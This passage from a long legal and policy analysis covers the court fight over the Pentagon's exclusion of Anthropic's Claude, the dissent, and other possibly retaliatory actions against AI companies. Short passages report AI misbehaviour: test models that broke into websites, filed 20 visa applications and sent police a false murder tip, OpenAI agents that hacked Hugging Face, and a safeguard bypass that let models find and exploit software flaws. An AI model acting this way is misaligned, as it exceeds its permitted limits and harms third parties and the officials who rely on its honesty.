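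On 3 June, after the hearing, the Pentagon refused to reconsider the exclusion. Anthropic filed a second petition against that refusal as a precaution (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), and the court combined the two petitions. The refusal turned out to help the Pentagon.

### What counts as manipulation

Section 4713 applies if there is a risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product in a way that would "deny" its function to the user. The Pentagon said Anthropic fitted this description because it controls what Claude will do. Anthropic said Congress was concerned with people who secretly interfere with a product.

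Katsas agreed with the Pentagon. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as helping to make biological or chemical weapons, and to follow a constitution, a written set of principles on matters such as avoiding harm and respecting privacy. The majority concluded that a company manipulates a product's design when it builds in such limits, and that the limits can stop a government user from getting what it asked for. It noted that they had already done so more than once.

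Anthropic's reasons did not affect this conclusion. Katsas accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

This reading also made much of the technical evidence that had helped Anthropic in San Francisco irrelevant. Anthropic told both courts that it has no "kill switch" and cannot alter a model once the Pentagon has it. The majority answered that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It will want new versions, which Anthropic will have trained. Lin had relied on the Pentagon's tests of new versions, but if openly announced limits count as manipulation, the Pentagon doesn't have to show that anyone would hide a flaw from those tests.

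The majority also relied on an Anthropic executive's questions about a military operation. Bot Mutiny reports that press articles in the court file linked the questions to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. According to the articles, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence software company, about its technology's role in the operation. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. The majority described the episode as a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude, one that had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. The questions are weak evidence that Anthropic would disable its software, though they are better evidence that the two sides could disagree about the limits on its use when an operation was at stake.

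The majority only briefly addressed whether the Pentagon could have done something less drastic. Ending the Pentagon's own contract would not have removed Claude from products its contractors supplied. Officials would have had to examine those uses one contractor at a time to find out which were safe. The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably avoid the delay and expense by "making a clean break".

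### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson thought the case depended on the words "or otherwise manipulate", which end a list that begins with sabotage. She accepted that "manipulate" can mean either to control something by hand or by machine, as one manipulates a doorknob, or to interfere with it deceptively. Courts commonly use the specific words in a list to interpret a general word at the end, and here the earlier words include "maliciously". She concluded that Congress meant intentionally subversive acts carried out by deception, according to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic's First Amendment Claim Against Department of War Rejected* (2026).

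In her dissent, she argued that Anthropic fell outside the definition because the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. That was enough for her to decide the case in Anthropic's favour, so she did not discuss free speech. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse incorrectly summarises her dissent as arguing that Anthropic did fall within the definition.

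Henderson's reading leaves no word in the list redundant. If any control over a product counts as manipulation, Congress had no need to mention sabotage or malicious functions, since both are ways of controlling a product. But the text also gives the majority some support. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one of the verbs, and a company can extract data from a customer's system without malice. Congress also wrote "any person" in 2018, although the Pentagon's older statute said "an adversary". That change shows that the supplier need not be an enemy, but it is less clear that it shows anything about what the supplier must do, because "any person" also covers an American employee who plants a bug.

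The majority's reading is very broad in practice. Every major AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly included a "safety layer", so all of them manipulate their products in Katsas's sense. The Pentagon can exclude them only if it also finds the risk significant and the exclusion necessary, but judges will usually defer to it on both. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to give Hegseth what he wanted or "risk being designated a national security threat".

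Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for important parts of its ruling. He thinks that what members of Congress wrote and said while passing the law shows they had different threats in mind. He acknowledged that this material cannot settle a case alone, but argued that Supreme Court justices of differing views have recently been willing to use it.

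A defender of the majority can answer that laws often reach further than the problem that prompted them, because judges apply the words that Congress passed. In *Oncale v. Sundowner Offshore Services* (1998), the Supreme Court applied a ban on sex discrimination to harassment between men, which was hardly what Congress had been worried about in 1964. That answer works well when the words are clear, but the dictionary gives both meanings of "manipulate", so judges need something else to choose between them. Henderson relied mainly on the rest of the sentence in the statute, so Anthropic's statutory argument does not depend on the history.

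### Notice after the exclusion

Hegseth skipped the advance notice that Section 4713 normally requires, claiming an urgent national security interest. Anthropic calls that claim "a single conclusory sentence". The company received notice on 4 March, after he had signed the determination.

The majority thought that any failure by Hegseth to follow the statute had become harmless, so it did not need to decide whether he had complied. On 19 March the Pentagon sent Anthropic a further notice with supporting documents, the same day its lawyers opposed the company's emergency motion in court. Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected its arguments on 3 June. Because Anthropic had now been heard and had lost, the majority wrote, it "can no longer show prejudice from failing to receive an earlier opportunity". The court also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to act quickly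 justified giving notice afterwards.

The first holding makes some practical sense. If the court had found a violation, it would probably have sent the matter back to the same official, who had already read and rejected Anthropic's objections. But the holding leaves the statute's requirement of advance notice rather weak. An agency could exclude a supplier without notice, hear its objections three months later, reject them, and then tell a court that advance notice would have made no difference. An official who has publicly called a company a danger to national security is also less likely to change his mind than one who hasn't yet decided.

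The constitutional holding is harder to square with the court's earlier decisions. In August it required advance notice for Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, unless there was a particular need for haste. In 2001 it set a similar rule for an Iranian opposition group that the State Department had designated as a terrorist organisation. Anthropic complained that an American company now "receives less procedural protection than purported foreign terrorist organizations". The Pentagon's best answer is that software in use during a war can do more immediate harm than a sensor maker on a government list. But the Pentagon planned to keep using Anthropic's software for up to six months.

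### The contract term and the advocacy

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech and that the exclusion was a serious enough penalty to support a First Amendment retaliation claim. The claim failed because the judges found "no causal connection between the two", according to the passage Reason reprinted.

Katsas thought the order of events suggested that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because of its refusal in the negotiations, not its opinions. Anthropic had supported limits on AI since its founding and described them as the company's purpose. The Pentagon knew this and still gave it a share of a large AI contract in July 2025. In January 2026 Amodei published his long essay on AI-powered weapons and surveillance, and the Pentagon went on negotiating. Anthropic's opinions had not changed when the Pentagon excluded it, which happened only after the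 talks failed and within a week of Amodei's final refusal.

The majority gave little weight to Hegseth's insults and thought his post was about the contract. "The nub of this dispute was contractual," Katsas wrote. In the post, Hegseth had called Anthropic's behaviour a lesson in "how not to do business" with the Pentagon, demanded access to its models for every lawful purpose, and objected to a company having a veto over military decisions.

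This is a good argument about Anthropic's general advocacy. It would be very surprising if the Pentagon had excluded a supplier because its chief executive wanted more regulation of AI, after ignoring those views for more than a year. But in February, along with the refusal, there was a newly public quarrel in which Anthropic criticised the department's own demands. Officials may tolerate an essay about democracy and still punish a supplier that embarrasses them in the press. Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both the refusal and the criticism, so the timing doesn't show which one the Pentagon was reacting to.

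The answer therefore depends a good deal on which speech a judge considers. In its introduction, the majority described the speech as Anthropic's "support for greater governmental regulation of AI technology", while Lin focused on the company's criticism of the Pentagon. In its First Amendment passage, as printed by Reason, the majority responds to Hegseth's post but does not mention Anthropic's best evidence, the complaint about the press in Michael's memorandum.

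The majority could have reached the same result in a way that was easier to defend on appeal. It could have accepted that speech played some part and then asked whether the Pentagon would have excluded Claude anyway. The government would have had the burden of proof, but it also had strong evidence. On 24 February, two days before Amodei's public refusal, Hegseth privately told him that the Pentagon would designate the company if it did not accept the term. That threat makes a same-decision defence quite plausible for an exclusion limited to the Pentagon's own supply chain. The majority instead reached the bolder conclusion that there was no connection at all between the speech and the exclusion.

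### The military's choice of supplier

The government's case is more persuasive without the talk of sabotage. Suppose an air defence battery uses an AI model to sort incoming missiles from decoys. The enemy jams its radio link, and the crew wants the system to fire without waiting for approval from headquarters. The law might allow this, but a contract that prohibits "lethal autonomous warfare" could be read either way, and a model trained on that principle might hesitate even if the company's lawyers would have said yes. The commander needs to know beforehand whether the system can be used this way, and even a supplier that is honest about its limits and would never tamper with anything can leave that uncertain.

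Buyers in less dangerous trades often refuse to accept such uncertainty. A hospital would not buy a ventilator if the manufacturer reserved the right to decide which patients were suitable. The military has a stronger reason to refuse, because voters can hold the President and Congress, but not Anthropic's board, to account for how the armed forces fight. The majority recognised as serious Anthropic's worry that an AI model might invent a target and kill the wrong people. It concluded that the President and the Secretary of War must weigh that danger against the danger of a model that stops working.

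Judges also have good reasons to defer to the military's judgment here. They see a few hundred pages of documents, months later, and have no experience of running a war. If they wrongly keep a supplier in place, soldiers may die, while a supplier they wrongly exclude mostly loses money. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), when it deferred to naval officers who said that sonar restrictions meant to protect whales would damage their training.

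Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon. In his response to the San Francisco ruling, he agreed with Lin that invoking "national security" must not end judicial review, but he said she had overlooked what the Pentagon must be able to demand from a supplier of essential AI. His position is more careful than the one Hegseth took on social media, because it leaves companies free to criticise the government and accepts that courts may examine the government's reasons.

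Fifteen briefs supported Anthropic, including ones from 149 former judges, former heads of the armed services, and employees of OpenAI and Google. The retired military leaders' support makes it harder to say that only people outside national security objected.

Almost nobody in the litigation disputed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude. The harder question is whether its freedom to choose suppliers also justifies formally finding that the company is a security risk. The majority thought it did, because Claude was inside other contractors' products. But Hegseth had already ordered officials in a January memorandum to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract. A similar clause for AI inside contractors' products would probably have removed Claude from military work gradually, and would have applied equally to every supplier with similar limits. The Pentagon could reply that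 amending thousands of existing contracts takes time, but the exclusion was also slow, and Claude was still on some classified systems in September.

Judges may defer to officials about how dangerous something is, but the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024) that they must decide for themselves what a statute means. Hegseth's views about military need therefore cannot settle whether Congress meant "manipulate" to cover an open refusal. The government's practical argument is stronger on whether the Pentagon should have to use Claude than on whether this law allowed it to exclude Anthropic.

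### Whether the two courts disagree

The D.C. Circuit said that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of Section 3252, which has a narrower definition than the statute before the appeals court. The two rulings are consistent on the statutes, because a company that openly restricts its product may fall outside a law about adversaries who subvert systems but inside a law about any person who manipulates technology. The government had already told the appeals court, a week after Lin's judgment, that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

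The courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed the President's directive, Hegseth's order to contractors and the actions of more than a dozen agencies. Much of her reasoning on motive relied on their breadth, because a failed negotiation with the Pentagon does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission should stop using Claude. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only an exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which a failed negotiation explains much better. A judge could consistently think that Hegseth's order to contractors was a punishment and that the Section 4713 exclusion was a purchasing decision.

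That explanation is incomplete, because Lin also found the Section 3252 designation retaliatory. Hegseth signed both designations on 3 March, after the same negotiations, and relied on Michael's memorandum for both. He is unlikely to have signed one out of anger at Anthropic's speech and the other out of concern about a contract term. The two courts looked at much the same evidence of his motive and disagreed. Lin called the government's record "slim", while Katsas thought the Pentagon had "ample support".

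Lin and the majority also disagreed about fair procedure. Both considered a company that had learned the reasons for its exclusion only after it took effect, and both had the Hesai decision available. Lin thought the Pentagon's plan to keep using Claude undercut its claim of urgency. The majority accepted that claim and considered a hearing after the exclusion sufficient. A difference in the facts may partly explain this, since the Pentagon held a formal reconsideration under Section 4713 and issued a decision.

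Neither court has authority over the other. Appeals from San Francisco go to the Ninth Circuit, which may find the Washington opinion persuasive but does not have to follow it. If the Ninth Circuit agreed with Lin about Hegseth's motive, the Supreme Court would have a stronger reason to take up the dispute. For now, contractors have to follow both rulings. They may use Claude in their civilian work and in products for civilian agencies, but not in what they deliver to the Pentagon.

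### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel to reconsider the case, or all the court's active judges to rehear it. The company argued that the decision raised "questions of exceptional importance" and conflicted with earlier rulings, including Lin's, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The petition's strongest argument is about the statute. Anthropic said the majority had given the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence that they had bad motives. The government can point out that the Secretary must still make written findings and defend them in court. But a court that defers to him on the size of the risk, and treats every restriction on a product as manipulation, will seldom have grounds to reject those findings. The petition's argument would interest even software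 companies that have no opinion about autonomous weapons, since most of them restrict how customers use their products.

Anthropic based its free speech argument on Hegseth's own words. Besides "sanctimonious rhetoric", he had written of "defective altruism", a pun on effective altruism, a philanthropic movement linked to some of the company's founders. The phrase attacks beliefs, has little to do with contract terms, and shows a hostility that the majority never really denied. Anthropic still has to persuade the full court that this hostility contributed to the exclusion, and the majority's timeline is a serious obstacle.

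The remaining arguments concern notice under the statute and the Constitution. They may appeal to judges who would rather not rule on Hegseth's motives, because the full court could restore the rule in its earlier cases without deciding the other issues. That would help future suppliers more than it would help Anthropic, which has already had its hearing.

Morse based his prediction of a rehearing on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings that favoured the executive. That is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare. Henderson's dissent improves the odds a little because it gives the other judges a fully argued alternative from a Republican appointee.

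The request was still pending on 20 November. If the court grants it, the panel's judgment will ordinarily lose its force, but the exclusion will continue unless the judges also suspend it. If the court refuses, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to hear the case.

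## Which other official actions against AI companies have been called retaliation?

On 12 June 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were pending, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The Standing (2026), an anonymous online tracker, lists the order under "Federal Retaliation Against Anthropic Over AI-Use Limits". Critics have also suggested that a federal investigation, a purchasing rule and a state attorney general's letters may have been retaliation.

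Most of these actions are weaker examples of retaliation than the February measures, because officials usually had a reason that did not depend on the company's opinions or made the same demand of its rivals.

### The export order

Lutnick's order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours, according to a letter from Democratic senators that Senator Warner's office (2026) published in August.

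Lutnick said military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, cites public reports that a US company had alerted senior officials to a way around the models' safeguards. Somebody who used it could get the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them.

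The timing and the officials' words both favour the government. The order came shortly after Anthropic released the models and more than three months after the company's public quarrel with the Pentagon. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing vulnerabilities, as Lawrence reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). This complaint was about how the company handled a security problem, not about its views on surveillance or weapons.

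Whether officials treated Anthropic and OpenAI equally is harder to judge. Anthropic said that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same vulnerabilities, yet Lutnick's letter bound only Anthropic. But around the same time, OpenAI limited access to its next model, GPT-5.6, after talks with the administration, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models*. Officials gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, possibly because Anthropic's models were already on sale when officials heard about the problem.

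The order was also much broader than its stated purpose. Fear of Chinese and Russian spies does not explain why a Canadian engineer at Anthropic needed a licence. Judge Lin had treated similar overreach in the February measures as a sign that security was not the real motive, but here it could equally be a sign of haste. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

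Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models four days later. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed to conditions, including looking for security problems proactively. Those conditions, and the fact that he settled within 18 days, suggest that Lutnick was not punishing the company for its opinions. The senators who demanded an explanation in August also accepted that the administration "may have been responding to real security concerns".

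A claim that Lutnick exceeded his legal powers looks more promising than a retaliation claim, and it doesn't require proof that Amodei's essays motivated him. The Commerce Department had advised businesses since 2009 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, and Mayer Brown noted that Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing in part that the department had exceeded its authority.

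By September, Lutnick indicated that Anthropic and the President were "in tune", while Emil Michael insisted that the Pentagon still considered the company a supply chain risk, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic faces different government responses as Pentagon battle continues* (2026). This open disagreement suggests that Anthropic was in separate disputes with separate departments rather than facing a single campaign.

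### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

The FTC had already examined AI companies. It sent OpenAI a long demand for documents in 2023, under a Democratic chair. In September 2025, under the Republican Andrew Ferguson, it questioned seven companies, not including Anthropic, about chatbots that act as companions to children.

The FTC's current inquiry began in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). On 14 October the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas, each more than 50 pages long. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reports that it sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC's power here covers unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, so it needs a possible harm to consumers,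 not just a concern about AI.

A regulator with no opinion about either company would have had good reason to investigate, because both had disclosed that unreleased models had broken into websites or behaved deceptively during testing. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. Philadelphia police said they had received a false tip about a murder from another Anthropic model. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) describes both incidents.

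The best evidence against retaliation is that OpenAI received the same subpoena. OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon on the day that Hegseth cut off Anthropic, and unlike Anthropic, it had not backed California's safety law. An official who wanted to punish Anthropic for its safety position had no obvious reason to subpoena OpenAI too.

On 26 October, the day Anthropic began pitching its shares to investors, an FTC spokesperson confirmed that the agency had demanded testimony from the company's executives. The spokesperson said that people at other AI companies had also received such demands, but would not say who. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, wrote that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning that it would face disproportionate scrutiny.

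The timing looks bad but is weak evidence of retaliation, because Curi reported on 15 October, eleven days before Anthropic published its share offering documents, that the FTC planned to make top AI executives testify. The refusal to name anyone else is more troubling, because it left Anthropic as the only company investors could connect with the demand. If OpenAI executives turn out to have received the same demand on the same day, the suspicion of retaliation will largely disappear.

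The officials involved give Anthropic a further reason to worry. Ferguson ran the FTC when it lost to Media Matters over a demand that a judge thought was probably retaliatory. He and several other officials now co-chair the White House's Super Intelligence Force, which deals with advanced AI. One of them, Michael, wrote the Pentagon's memorandum against Anthropic. On 9 October the group's leaders accused the company of "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". President Trump had mocked Amodei in September as a "perfect little angel", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026).

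This shows that hostile officials had a way to influence the FTC, but not that they used it. The group issued a statement about the visa applications and similar incidents, telling every AI company to report such incidents immediately. Its leaders announced no penalty.

In its share offering documents, Anthropic told investors that it might be "disproportionately or selectively targeted" by officials because of its political engagement. The possible forms it listed included investigations, licensing restrictions and action against employees' visas, according to *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be ‘Targeted’ Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026). Lawyers include every plausible risk in these documents because investors can sue over an omission. The passage is therefore good evidence of Anthropic's fears but weak evidence that the FTC was targeting it.

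If Anthropic did sue, the FTC would have a strong same-decision defence. Unlike in the Media Matters case, it had an obvious reason to investigate from the start, because both companies had publicly described the incidents. The request for marketing materials is legitimate, since they could show whether a company had misled customers about its product's safety. The FTC would find it harder to justify asking for drafts of Amodei's essays or Anthropic's messages to members of Congress about AI laws, because those would reveal a lot about the company's politics but very little about whether anybody had misled a customer.

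### Buying rules that apply to everyone

President Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in July 2025, requiring agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", means factual accuracy and honesty about uncertainty. Under the second, "ideological neutrality", developers should not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Agencies must write these principles into their contracts. If an agency ends a contract because the supplier broke them and failed to fix the problem, the supplier must pay for removing the model.

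Trump justified the order by saying that some models had put ideology above accuracy. One of his examples was a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders, in the images it produced. He did not name the companies responsible. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the order a threat to civil liberties, mainly because it would press developers to build models that suit the government's politics. That is a serious free speech objection, but it is different from a claim of retaliation.

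Under a general buying rule, every supplier knows in advance what the government wants to buy, and a company can meet the rule while still criticising it. A penalty on one speaker depends on what the company has already said, so the company cannot escape it by changing the product. Suppose two companies sell agencies identical models, and one publishes an article calling the order foolish. The order is working as a general rule if both can still bid, but an agency that turns away only the company that published the article is retaliating, whatever it says about neutrality.

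General rules can still violate the First Amendment. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that groups adopt a policy opposing prostitution before they could receive federal money to fight AIDS abroad. The Court said the government may decide what it pays for but may not use the money to control what recipients say outside the programme. By that reasoning, the Treasury can require a supplier to provide a politically neutral chatbot for taxpayers, but not to make its consumer chatbot neutral too.

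Trump's order mostly stays on the right side of that line, because it covers only what agencies buy. Its weakness is that "neutrality" is a vague standard. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and none from the right. An official who disliked a company could probably find a few answers from its model that broke the standard, and overlook similar answers from a company on better terms with the White House. Anyone who suspected this would need to compare how the agency had treated several suppliers' models.

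The federal rules on usage limits raise the same problem. In March, soon after the ban on Anthropic, the General Services Administration proposed adding a clause similar to the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" term to civilian agencies' AI contracts. The dispute with Anthropic very likely influenced the proposal, but that does not make it retaliation, since governments often write rules after a supplier surprises them. Whether a developer lost sales would depend on whether it accepted the clause, not on what it had said publicly about the clause or autonomous weapons. The clause may well be unwise, especially for agencies that have no military work. It would become evidence of retaliation only if officials enforced it against critics and exempted everyone else.

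### Two states and two kinds of case

Andrew Bailey, then Missouri's Republican attorney general, came closer to penalising an opinion than the FTC did. In July 2025 he wrote to Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI because chatbots had put President Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Microsoft's chatbot had reportedly refused to give a ranking. Bailey said the companies might be deceiving consumers by presenting biased answers as neutral, and he demanded internal records about how they trained their models.

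Bailey's own words are the best evidence against him, since he openly objected to an unfavourable opinion of a politician. His legal case was also weak, because consumer law deals with false or misleading claims, and nobody can prove that a ranking of presidents is false. A company that advertised its chatbot as politically impartial might be more open to a claim, but that claim would concern the advertisement rather than the chatbot's answer about Trump.

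Bailey wrote to four competitors, but this is weaker evidence against retaliation than it would normally be. He chose them because of answers about the President, and a company that faces a demand over an opinion is no freer to express it when three others face the same demand. Bailey had also lost a similar dispute before, over his demand for Media Matters' records.

Unlike Media Matters, the companies would have faced the unsettled question of whether a chatbot's answers are protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that they are, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. None of the four companies had taken a public position on how to rank the presidents. The Missouri letters therefore concern chatbots' answers, and are only indirectly a precedent for a company that takes a public position on AI safety.

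California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over an attack in July, when OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times (2026). Its case doesn't depend on anything OpenAI has published about AI safety. The lawsuit names no other company, but that is weak evidence of a retaliatory motive because OpenAI's agents carried out the attack.

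OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot", and the state's lawyers may want to quote that. They could, because the Supreme Court said in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993) that the First Amendment does not stop a court from using someone's words as evidence of what they intended. The state is suing the company over the break-in, not over what it said about it, though the company may come to regret being candid.

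Another lawsuit against OpenAI is closer to the boundary because the company's statements are themselves the alleged wrong. Curi reported that a group of state attorneys general accused OpenAI on 14 October of misleading users, including children, about how safe its chatbot is. A state may punish a misleading claim about a product, such as "our chatbot is safe for children", but not a safety position such as "Congress should regulate chatbots", even if legislators disagree with it. An attorney general who blurred the two, for example by treating a company's policy essays as false advertising, would give the company a much stronger retaliation claim.

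### Cases abroad

The best-known foreign penalties on AI companies concern personal data or what a chatbot said, not a developer's views on AI risk. Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 over how OpenAI collected and used people's data. In July 2025 a Turkish court ordered a block on some output from xAI's chatbot Grok after it insulted President Erdoğan. The Turkish order punished political expression, but Grok had produced the insults in reply to users, and xAI itself had not taken a position.

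X, which Musk's xAI had bought, said in July 2025 that a French criminal investigation into its algorithm was politically motivated. Prosecutors later extended the investigation to Grok, which had produced Holocaust denial and sexual images of real people, and they searched X's Paris offices in February 2026. Holocaust denial is a crime in France whoever publishes it, and prosecutors could cite Grok's output as evidence, though Musk's loud criticism of European governments gave some grounds for suspecting a political motive.

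A penalty for a safety position would be harder to detect in China. Developers there need regulators' approval before they offer a chatbot to the public, and officials can delay approval without giving a reason. Regulators stopped Ant's share sale after Jack Ma gave a famous speech, so outsiders could compare the dates. They couldn't do that if a developer raised its concerns only in a private meeting and then waited months for approval.

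## Why might retaliation silence AI companies on safety?

When the government penalises one company for speaking, others may keep quiet although no official has threatened them. Anthropic's supporters fear that this will happen across the AI industry, and that the public will lose more from it than the companies do. Their argument rests on four premises:

1. AI companies know things about their models that outsiders do not.
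2. The public and legislators need that knowledge to make good decisions about AI.
3. A visible penalty on one company raises the expected cost of speaking for all of them.
4. Companies therefore say less, and governments make policy with worse information.

The first premise is the easiest to support. A developer tests a model for months before anyone else can use it, and sees failures that it may never publish. Even a large customer can misunderstand basic facts about a model. The Pentagon had been using Claude for a year when Emil Michael wrongly wrote that Anthropic could switch it off during a military operation.

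As for the second premise, even officials who oversee the government can struggle to learn how it uses technology. FIRE et al.'s *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026) mentions a judge on the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which reviews national security surveillance, who admitted having trouble getting full accounts of the programmes. Members of Congress usually know less than that judge, and may not know there is anything to ask about until a supplier objects publicly.

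The other two premises are predictions about how companies behave, and they depend on costs and probabilities.

### An invented sum

Suppose Tarnbrook, an AI developer, finds that its newest model often misidentifies people in drone photographs. It considers publishing the results and arguing that no army should use such models to choose targets. The company and all figures here are invented.

Publishing is worth $5 million to Tarnbrook, mostly through recruitment and reputation. There is a 2% chance that officials will respond by barring the company from government work and warning its customers away, which would cost it $1 billion. The expected cost of publishing is therefore $20 million (2% of $1 billion). Tarnbrook stays silent, even if publishing would have saved the public $500 million by preventing mistakes, because none of that would go to Tarnbrook.

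Before officials had penalised anyone, Tarnbrook might have put the risk at 0.1%. The expected cost would then have been $1 million, and it would have published. With these figures, a company stays silent once it thinks the risk is above 0.5%, so a single well-publicised penalty elsewhere in the industry could be enough to silence it.

A quick court remedy changes Tarnbrook's decision by reducing the loss it expects. If the company were certain that a judge would halt the penalty within a month, it might expect to lose only $100 million in cancelled deals and legal fees, and it would then publish.

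| Tarnbrook's situation | Chance of a penalty | Average loss if penalised | Expected cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has been penalised yet | 0.1% | $1 billion | $1 million | Publish |
| Officials have penalised a competitor | 2% | $1 billion | $20 million | Stay silent |
| The same, with a quick court order certain | 2% | $100 million | $2 million | Publish |
| The same, with even odds of a quick order | 2% | $550 million | $11 million | Stay silent |

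The last row shows that Tarnbrook needs better than five-in-six odds of a quick court order before publishing makes sense. Anthropic won its preliminary injunction in San Francisco quickly, 27 days after the announcements, but the Washington court refused to suspend the other exclusion. The $100 million figure may also be optimistic, since Anthropic reported losing three deals worth more than $180 million within days. A victory two years later would help much less, because a company generally cannot recover lost sales from the federal government.

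The Supreme Court recognised the importance of protecting speech quickly in *Dombrowski v. Pfister* (1965), when a civil rights group in Louisiana faced prosecution under laws against subversion. According to Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, Justice William Brennan reasoned that appealing a conviction might protect the defendant but not other people who had been afraid to speak in the meantime.

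The calculation leaves out the option of saying something milder, which most companies would consider. Tarnbrook could publish a general statement that image recognition "has limitations", which would be worth perhaps $3 million to it and carry so little risk that the expected cost is $1 million. That is better for Tarnbrook than either silence or publishing the full results, so fear may produce vague statements more often than silence. *Fear and Free Speech* (Norton, 2025) makes a similar point, that speakers who fear punishment may speak less or "express themselves differently". The calculation also weights a $1 billion loss only by its probability, but a start-up that would go bankrupt from such a loss might stay silent even if retaliation were much less likely.

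### Who makes the argument

Most of the argument appears in friend-of-the-court briefs, which outsiders file to advise a judge. The 38 AI company employees who supported Anthropic came closest to stating the first two premises. They worried about the effect on debate among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". *OpenAI, Google Workers Back Anthropic In DOD Usage Feud* (Briseño, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI employees also told the San Francisco court about the dangers of lethal weapons without human oversight. Their employers compete with Anthropic and stood to gain from its exclusion, so the employees had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate the harm.

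Four technology trade associations, led by TechNet, supply better evidence for the third premise. They argued in a joint brief (Industry Trade Associations, 2026) that the Pentagon had introduced "a new and unbounded risk into every company's calculus". But they were mainly thinking of the decision whether to sell to the government at all. They spent about a page on their members' own freedom of speech, and far more on the cost of removing Claude from products. They also described their members' difficulties without naming the companies, which is sensible if the companies are nervous but makes the claims harder to check.

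The free-speech group FIRE, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other organisations made the broadest version of the argument. They argued that the designation would send "a strong signal to the business community" that the government will punish disagreement by any means it has. They compared it with the sanctions on Harvard in May 2025, which Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem presented as a warning to all universities. That comparison helps to explain the third premise, since an official who presents a punishment as a warning wants others besides its target to change their behaviour.

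A narrower version of the chilling-effect argument is easier to defend. Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), a free-market group, accepted that the Pentagon could consider a supplier's ethical limits and drop its contract because of them. It objected to a ban that covered agencies and contracts unconnected with those limits, and called the ban an attempt to "chill similar speech going forward". It also cited evidence that financial firms, a national grocery chain and a pharmaceutical company had become reluctant to work with Anthropic. Losing business like this would worry other AI developers more than losing a Pentagon contract, because most of their customers are private businesses.

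Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote of the penalty in August that a public example "by definition, operates by deterring third-party behavior". The third parties here were presumably other AI companies and defence contractors. This is a good argument about what officials were trying to do, but an example can fail to deter anyone. Lin's order is a little inconsistent about whether the deterrence had already happened. She wrote in a heading that the measures "Have Chilled Speech", but in the passage on the wider industry she described them as "risking significant chilling effects".

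### Uncertainty and its critics

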